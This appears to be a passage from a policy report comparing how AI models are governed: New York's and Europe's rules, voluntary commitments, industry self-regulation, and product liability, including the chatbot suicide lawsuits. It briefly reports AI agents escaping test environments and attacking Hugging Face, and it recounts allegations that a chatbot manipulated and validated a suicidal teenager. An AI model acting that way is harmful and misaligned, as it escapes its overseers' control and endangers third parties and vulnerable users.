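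New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill in 2025, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the amended act of March 2026 omits the ban. The amendments also reduced the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

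New York kept some advantages over California. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, though it defines an incident the same way, so developers presumably wouldn't have had to report the Hugging Face attack there either. Its Department of Financial Services can write further rules, a power California's agency mostly lacks, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. That could let New York close gaps without new legislation. Large developers will also pay for the office that supervises them.

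Developers covered by New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* must also register before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. Under the New York State Senate's text of the act, the registration identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. It is not a safety licence, because it does not cover whether a model is safe.

The office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Both states' laws may yet face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

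### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than a report. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can add other models to this category. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

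These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Each signatory decides in advance how much of each risk is acceptable. It may release the model only if the risk is within those limits, and it normally has to send the Commission's AI Office a full report by the time of release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified.

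OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, but has to find its own way to show that it does.

The EU's AI Act requires a company to reduce serious risks from its model, but the company judges whether it has reduced them enough. It can then sell the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. American carmakers certify their own cars in a fairly similar way, but nobody has written the equivalent of a crash test for AI models.

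These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies that ignored them until a year later (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a company merely for refusing a request for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

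The possible fines in Europe are large enough to matter. Europe could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. California could fine the same company $1 million, which it earns in under half an hour.

It is less clear how often the European Commission will use these powers. It calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and said this would not change in August, though it has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped their test environments. Discussions make sense while everyone is still learning what a good risk assessment looks like, but they are private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is cooperating or stalling.

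The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were also due to apply from August 2026, but European legislators have postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess these themselves, as most manufacturers do with their products for the CE mark. The package that postponed the rules also bans AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

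### Have companies kept their word?

In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had made the White House commitments. They wrote a detailed marking scheme for the eight commitments and gave credit only for what companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

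A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and the study could credit only the work they disclosed. But people who rely on public promises can't see undisclosed work either, and the gap between OpenAI's score and the average suggests that most companies could have disclosed far more than they did.

The British experience is harder to excuse. After the Bletchley summit, the government understood that developers would let AISI test new models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in May 2024 the House of Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to get access to some of them. The committee wanted the government to name the developers that had refused and publish their reasons. Companies that refused access avoided the inconvenience of outside tests and could stay anonymous.

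Companies have also used labels to postpone disclosure. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, to the public as "experimental", and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. SB 53 would make this harder, because its deadline applies whenever a developer makes a new frontier model available to others for use. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company might try to stretch that exemption, but could hardly apply it to a release to millions of people.

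California's legislators drew a similar conclusion from the voluntary period. In SB 53's findings, they credit the major developers with publishing frameworks voluntarily but describe the reporting as too inconsistent to protect the public. Brookings calls the act an attempt to make years of corporate promises enforceable by the state.

Nobody outside the government can yet say how well companies have obeyed the law. The first official summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, and it will be anonymized. An early dispute suggests that enforcement will involve arguments over rules that companies wrote themselves, and that a company can use ambiguity in its own rules as an excuse. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI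 replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Singer and colleagues, reviewing the act after a year, call it a critical first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. They also list choices the state still has to make, including how detailed a framework should be. These are large gaps. The law is based on "trust but verify", so it depends on the evaluation capacity that they say California must strengthen.

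### Who checks the companies' own marks?

Critics object that companies assess their own safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California cannot systematically verify compliance and will have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom, who signed the act, as admitting that it "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody verifies whether companies have carried out the plans they disclose.

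A developer's staff choose which tests to run, how hard to try to make the model misbehave and when to stop looking. Even an honest team may well stop early when it has worked on a model for a year and the launch date is approaching.

Two companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

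Having someone work inside an AI company for months is an improvement on giving outsiders access to finished models. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* criticized companies for granting access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Someone inside the company can ask why it dropped a test, which an outsider with only the finished model cannot do.

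Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large American banks, but those examiners work for the government. A bank can't send them away, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and neither company has to hold back a model because an evaluator objects. If an evaluator agrees to delay publication, its warning may appear after the model's release, and readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing.

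A law could fix most of this by requiring every large developer to admit evaluators it can't choose or dismiss. California has moved toward such a requirement. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* describes new acts that set up a system to certify independent AI auditors, with a full registry due by January 2029. The acts don't yet require an audit of any model, and developers will probably have released several more generations of models by 2029.

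Independence may be harder to secure than access. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Another co-writer now works at the California agency that receives developers' incident reports. *Trust but Verify* discloses all this, and the moves don't make its argument wrong, but they raise the same worry as officials leaving a regulator for the industry.

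### A regulator run by the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that AI companies pay for a shared body to test their models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for hacking, biological dangers and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

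OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is reportedly named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

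Two weeks later Trump and six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that its commitments are voluntary. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and supervision by their boards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had made promises to Biden in 2023, but xAI, the sixth company, had not. The accord also encourages the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that the administration will let the companies form their own regulator.

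An industry regulator could hire experts at industry salaries and change its tests without waiting for Congress. It would also help careful companies, because a 30-day review for all companies would delay their competitors too.

The most worrying precedent is the credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to mortgage investments that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reduces this danger by giving more board seats to members of the public than to the industry. It also has thousands of member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. An AI regulator would start with about six members, and losing one of the largest could severely reduce its budget.

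The companies would also influence what counts as safe. The Council on Foreign Relations expects them to concentrate on whether AI can develop itself, how well it can help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and whether people can control it. Those are probably the right priorities for preventing a catastrophe, but they leave out much of what worries the public, such as privacy and children's safety. In July the council proposed that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that the writing of standards be funded only from outside the industry. This division is sensible because even honest tests would be unreliable if the standards were biased.

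American nuclear companies offer a more encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and reports the grades to the industry's chief executives. The companies had a strong reason to take it seriously, because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with much of the industry's later improvement. But he found that it relied on the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut down a plant that ignored the institute's advice. The AI companies' regulator has no such support yet. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump's new AI task force will consider whether the government needs more powers to enforce the regulator's rules.

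## The case for liability when a product causes harm

American courts can already order a developer to pay when its product injures someone, whereas an industry regulator would need the government's backing. Some people want governments to rely mainly on this liability. They argue that a developer that has to pay for harm will test its models as thoroughly as the risk warrants, and that officials won't have to define "safe" in advance.

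If a medical chatbot has a 2 percent chance of containing a fault that would cause $50 million worth of injury, the expected loss is $1 million. A developer that must pay for the injuries would save money by running a $200,000 test that reliably finds the fault. It would skip a $3 million test, and rightly, because the test costs more than the expected harm it prevents. A regulator would need to know all these figures to require only the cheaper test, and the developer is more likely to know them.

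In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) proposed liability as the main way to regulate AI. They objected to the European approach of sorting AI by risk before anyone has been hurt. They would distinguish harm that arises within an AI system from harm that comes from outside it, and divide liability between developers and deployers, the companies that put a model to use.

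One advantage of liability for general-purpose models is that a court has to examine only the harm that occurred, while an authority approving a model has to guess what people will do with it. But liability usually puts most of the burden of proof on the people a model injures rather than on its developer.

### What an injured person has to prove

A claim of negligence means that the company failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, explained this as a comparison of costs, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Economists usually state his test like this. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which:

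cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a $1 million filter would cut the chance of criminals using a model for a $500 million cyberattack from 2 percent to 1 percent. The filter prevents $5 million of harm on average, so leaving it out is negligent. Juries rarely make this calculation. They would struggle with it here, because experts disagree about how likely such attacks are, and because an attack looks more likely once it has happened.

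Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the shooter's account eight months before she killed eight people. The firm also alleges that safety staff wanted to tell the police and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police. If the other allegations are true, the company failed to take a precaution that required only a phone call.

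Even so, the families must show that OpenAI had a legal duty to protect people it had never dealt with. In a separate suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A design defect claim concerns the product more than the company's conduct. American courts use two main tests. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, describe the chatbot this way in their suit, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the other, a product is defective if its design's risks outweigh its benefits, which often depends on whether the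 maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. For a chatbot that keeps talking to a suicidal teenager, a safer design might end the conversation and direct him to a crisis line. The Raines argue that OpenAI could already do this. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

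California's rule on the second test is unusually favourable to victims. Since *Barker v. Lull*, a 1978 case about a forklift, an injured person has had to show only that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Supporters of approval before release want AI developers to bear much the same burden, though California imposes it only after someone has been hurt.

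A maker can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. For example, a developer could be liable if its tests showed that its safeguards weaken during very long conversations and it didn't tell parents. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day the Raines sued. Warnings cost little, but they protect only the people who read them. Someone who catches a virus that a criminal made with a chatbot's help won't have seen the chatbot's warning.

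Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, even if the maker took every reasonable care. If an update makes a medical chatbot recommend ten times the right dose, the developer is liable to the injured patient even if it tested the update carefully. This gives developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody else in the industry takes. Under negligence law, a developer can stop once its tests meet the standard a court would call reasonable.

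Strict liability for products still requires a defect, so a developer doesn't pay for all the harm people do with its model. A stricter rule applies to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, where the company pays for the damage even if nothing was defective. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts treat the development of frontier models the same way.

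Many legal systems give the maker a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was released. The EU's highest court ruled in 1997 that this depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of usual industry practice. Suppose someone finds a string of characters that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards. The developer might not be liable if nobody had thought of the method before the chatbot's release. But if a researcher had already published it, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying its competitors hadn't tested for it either.

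A defence for dangers that developers couldn't have found is a problem for anyone who wants liability to control the gravest risks of AI. Experts understand those risks least, so developers are most likely to escape payment where their tests matter most. Abolishing the defence may seem unfair, but making developers pay for these dangers would give them a reason to fund research into how to detect them.

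### The chatbot death cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a fictional character and that the app was defective. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, said she was not prepared to treat those words as speech at that stage. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction may be hard to maintain at trial, because a chatbot's design affects people almost entirely through what the chatbot writes.

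Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reported that Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits, including suits over the suicides of two teenagers. Garcia's suit was among them, so it never went to trial. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that the terms are confidential and that a settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. Garcia was entitled to settle, and a trial would have been painful. But liability is supposed to make other developers more careful by showing them what a mistake costs, and they can't learn that if the amount is secret.

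*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, concerns 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide that April. According to Edelson PC, which represents his parents, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and finally encouraged his suicide.

His parents also allege that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 2024 to beat a Google announcement, and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. Seven further suits, filed in November 2025, allege that OpenAI knowingly released the model too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously flattering (Fortune, 2025). These allegations are unproven. A short test isn't itself a defect, but it could help show negligence if the plaintiffs can establish that a longer one would have found the problem and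 that OpenAI would then have fixed it.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a passage AEI quotes, the company said ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted. This evidence is relevant but not conclusive, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and do harm in another.

The case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026 a judge combined it with 11 others for joint management and paused all 12 until a new judge took charge, according to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported combining the cases and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). A related federal case is going ahead separately after the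 judge refused to wait for the state courts, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated cases by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon, filed one of the newest. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes his 15-year-old son's conversations with ChatGPT about ancient philosophy. Habib says they persuaded the boy that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

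OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, strict product liability won't apply, and the families will have to show that OpenAI was careless. The families reply that they are suing over design decisions, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate, and that these are product defects like any other.

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The attorneys general mainly allege that the company told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

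Iowa added a legal claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and the states cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. If Iowa wins, liability will cover a developer's internal tests as well as its released products. But companies may respond to suits over their safety statements by making fewer such statements, which would leave the public knowing less.

### Shavell's four conditions

These cases concern identifiable people, harm that a court can measure and a written record of what the chatbot told them. Other possible harms from AI would be much harder to bring to court. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four conditions that help to explain when liability works better than regulation:

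- Companies know more about the risk than officials do.
- The company could pay for all the harm it might cause. If it couldn't, part of the harm costs it nothing and it will take too little care.
- Victims would be likely to sue. A company has less to fear from harm that is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is difficult to trace.
- The system is cheap to run. Courts have to deal only with accidents that happen, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike.

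Liability could work well for an AI tax adviser that makes expensive mistakes. Its developer knows best how often it goes wrong and can probably pay for the harm, and customers can show what they lost, so a regulator might add little. A lawsuit costs far more than most tax errors, but customers with the same complaint can sue together, and some lawyers charge only if they win.

If a terrorist used an AI model to start an epidemic, the developer might still know more than the government about the model, though perhaps not about pathogens. But it couldn't pay for the deaths, and investigators might never find out which model the terrorist used, or whether he would have succeeded without it. The low cost of running the courts would do little to make up for these problems.

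Contracts can also leave the wrong company liable. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that British law gives powerful developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. A hospital that buys an AI system can't retrain the underlying model, so making the hospital pay won't do much to make the model safer.

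Shavell thought that societies had broadly chosen sensibly between liability and regulation, but he also showed that they could use both. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulators know too little to set the right standard for each company, while companies take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both methods is generally better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower minimum standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits gives unusually dangerous companies a reason to exceed it.

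### Companies that can't pay

Supporters of approval rely heavily on the limit to what a company can lose, and it is the hardest problem for supporters of liability too. Economists call it the judgment-proof problem. What a company expects to pay is:

chance of the harm × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected loss to society is $100 million. A developer with $1 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $1 million. If a $20 million test would find and remove the danger, society would gain $80 million on balance. But the developer would spend $20 million to save $1 million, so it has no financial reason to run the test, even if the disaster would be ten times worse.

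One remedy is compulsory insurance. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if one of them has a serious accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion. The same amount of cover would raise the AI company's expected bill from $1 million to $16 million, which is still less than the test costs. An insurer might also inspect the model and charge careless developers more, but it would have trouble setting the price because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

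Weil suggests punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as a punishment. If a developer's model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for the larger risk as well. If such accidents happen 10 percent of the time, a hundred times as often as the catastrophe, an award of $1 billion each time would bring the expected payment up to the full $100 million.

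This is clever, but it works only if smaller accidents of a similar kind tend to precede catastrophes, and some catastrophes may come without warning. American courts would also have to change their approach. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so an accident that did $10 million of harm would normally justify less than $100 million in punitive damages.

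Character.AI got into difficulty at a far smaller scale. Its owner, once worth more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that the company estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. Disney opened the bidding at $20 million for part of the assets. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) said it was seeking to sell, license or dispose of all or substantially all of its assets. In early December it announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

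A jury can award more than that in a single case. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million after a crash involving its Autopilot driving software killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend. If several families won awards of that size against Character Technologies, they would receive a small fraction of the money. A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company, and the people it has injured are usually paid after lenders whose loans are secured by its assets. American courts also often sell a bankrupt company's assets free of earlier claims, so a buyer may be able to keep running the chatbots without owing anything to people they harmed before the sale.

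The company may have gone bankrupt for ordinary commercial reasons rather than because of lawsuits. Google was also a party to the January settlements with families, and it can pay. Still, a company can become unable to compensate people long before it causes a catastrophe, and a start-up that expects to run out of money anyway has little reason to fear a verdict three years later.

Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of Character.AI's data and models until it knows how the company built them, and suspects that the company had no right to some of the data, which includes users' private conversations. A pause would protect those users, but the assets may lose value in the meantime, leaving less for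 anyone the company owes.

### Compulsory tests combined with liability

The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modeled this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, developers choose how novel to make an algorithm. A more novel algorithm may be more useful, but its effects on other people are more uncertain, and developers don't naturally take those effects into account.

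Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing is enough for the best result for society. Either can keep a harmful algorithm from the public, but a developer that doesn't pay for harm to others still has poor incentives when choosing which algorithm to build. When tests are cheap, however, combining compulsory tests with liability comes close to the best result, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they might do.

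Even when a company couldn't pay for all the harm its model might cause, liability can discourage it from releasing the model once a test has shown the danger. Before a test, the $1 billion company in the example faces a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything. That is an expected loss of $1 million, too little to make the company run the $20 million test voluntarily. Suppose the government requires the test, and the result shows that the model has a 50 percent chance of causing the disaster. Releasing the model would now cost the company an expected $500 million, so it would probably hold the model back without being ordered to.

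The argument has limits. A company close to bankruptcy has little to lose by releasing a product even after a bad test result, and one that expects the release to earn $2 billion might go ahead anyway. The conclusion also assumes that tests are cheap and informative, which is reasonable for some harms and optimistic for others. But the model weakens the idea that governments must choose between checking products in advance and suing over them afterwards. A legislature could require tests without deciding what counts as a pass, and leave much of that decision to developers who know what a failure would cost them.

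### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software as a product, including AI that runs on the developer's own computers. This settles for the EU a question that OpenAI is contesting in San Francisco. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so a chatbot on sale before then generally stays under the old rules.

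Liability under the directive is strict. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider whether the product can keep learning after its sale. Victims can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which would matter in a case like Raine's. The directive covers neither purely financial losses, such as those from bad tax advice, nor discrimination by an AI system that sorts job applications. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude some open-weight models.

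The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the directive makes this easier in ways that matter for AI:

- If the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
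- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The presumptions move part of the burden of proof to developers, though only after an injury, and give them a reason to keep good records of their tests.

Under the old directive, a maker could usually escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale. The new one removes this defence for software the maker still controls, so a developer can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a needed safety update. The new directive also narrows the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. That defence now depends on what people could have known throughout the time the developer controlled the product, so a company that learns of a danger six months after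 launch can no longer rely on having been ignorant at the start. Member states may also exclude this defence for certain types of product if they can justify doing so.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. Governments often miss such deadlines, and a victim can't normally base a claim against a private company on a directive alone. If a country is late, its courts would have to keep applying the old law, interpreting it as closely to the directive as its wording allows.

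In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims outside the first. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault, but would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone unfairly refused a loan by an AI system must therefore rely on discrimination law, data protection law or their own country's ordinary negligence rules, which vary a good deal from country to country.

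### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 two American senators, the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States. It would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue. Deployers would be liable too if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

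The bill would restrict contract terms that take away users' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which addresses some of the complaints of Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States whom victims could serve with a lawsuit. States could still pass stronger protections. The bill would not help someone injured by a company with no money, because it doesn't require developers to carry insurance.

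Other members of Congress want less liability. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish enough about how the systems work. That trade might be fair when users can check a system's answers, but it would remove a reason for developers to test for mistakes that a busy doctor is likely to miss.

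Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them. Until Congress acts, Americans will have to rely mostly on state law, and judges in different states may disagree about whether the same chatbot is a product.

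## The case for releasing first and correcting later

Liability law lets a company sell a product without permission and makes it pay if the product hurts someone. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, recommended a similar approach to new technology in general in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new things by default, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear, mostly through existing courts and laws. He thought anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance must first make a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

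Thierer's main example is the internet. In the 1990s American companies needed no licence to open an online shop or forum, and Congress protected them from most liability for what their users posted. The United States ended up with the world's largest internet companies. Biden drew the opposite lesson, because the same policy had let companies offer social media to teenagers before anyone knew how it would affect them.

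Thierer makes an exception for harm that is probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Much of his disagreement with supporters of pre-release approval is about how wide that exception should be. An open-weight model that might help someone start an epidemic could do irreversible and catastrophic harm, but nobody can show that the harm is probable.

### Regulating uses instead of models

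Supporters of this view think the danger of AI depends mostly on what people do with it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a rival species. They expect AI's effects to be large but to arrive slowly. In slides of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products companies build with it and from the spread of those products. People benefit or suffer mainly in the later stages, which gives governments time to make rules for particular uses.

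Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can be made safe on its own. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used to advertise or to steal passwords. An email provider can see who sent the message, where its links lead and how many other people received it, so the provider is better placed to stop the fraud.

The British government has adopted much of this reasoning. It told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AI has so many applications that most systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that publishes debates. That January it had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. This approach uses existing expertise. For example, a financial regulator knows what an unfair loan decision looks like, whether a clerk or a chatbot made it.

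Rules on how AI is used work best when the user is a business that a regulator can find and punish, but a criminal won't register his use of a model. Some uses also have no obvious regulator. For example, OpenAI's agents weren't serving patients, borrowers or any other customers when they attacked Hugging Face.

Britain's governing Labour Party once wanted both kinds of rule. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie argues that this promise relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities when Labour made it, and that models have since developed those abilities.

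Narayanan and Kapoor would deal with misuse mainly by preparing society to withstand harm from any source. Companies would fix software flaws faster, for example, and laboratories would screen orders for dangerous DNA. This makes sense because a criminal may use a foreign model or no AI at all. But defenders need time to prepare, and they may get it only if the developer holds its model back. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies brought forward their own move to stronger standards. If they had released the models first, attackers might have found the same weaknesses while everyone was still relying on the old cryptography.

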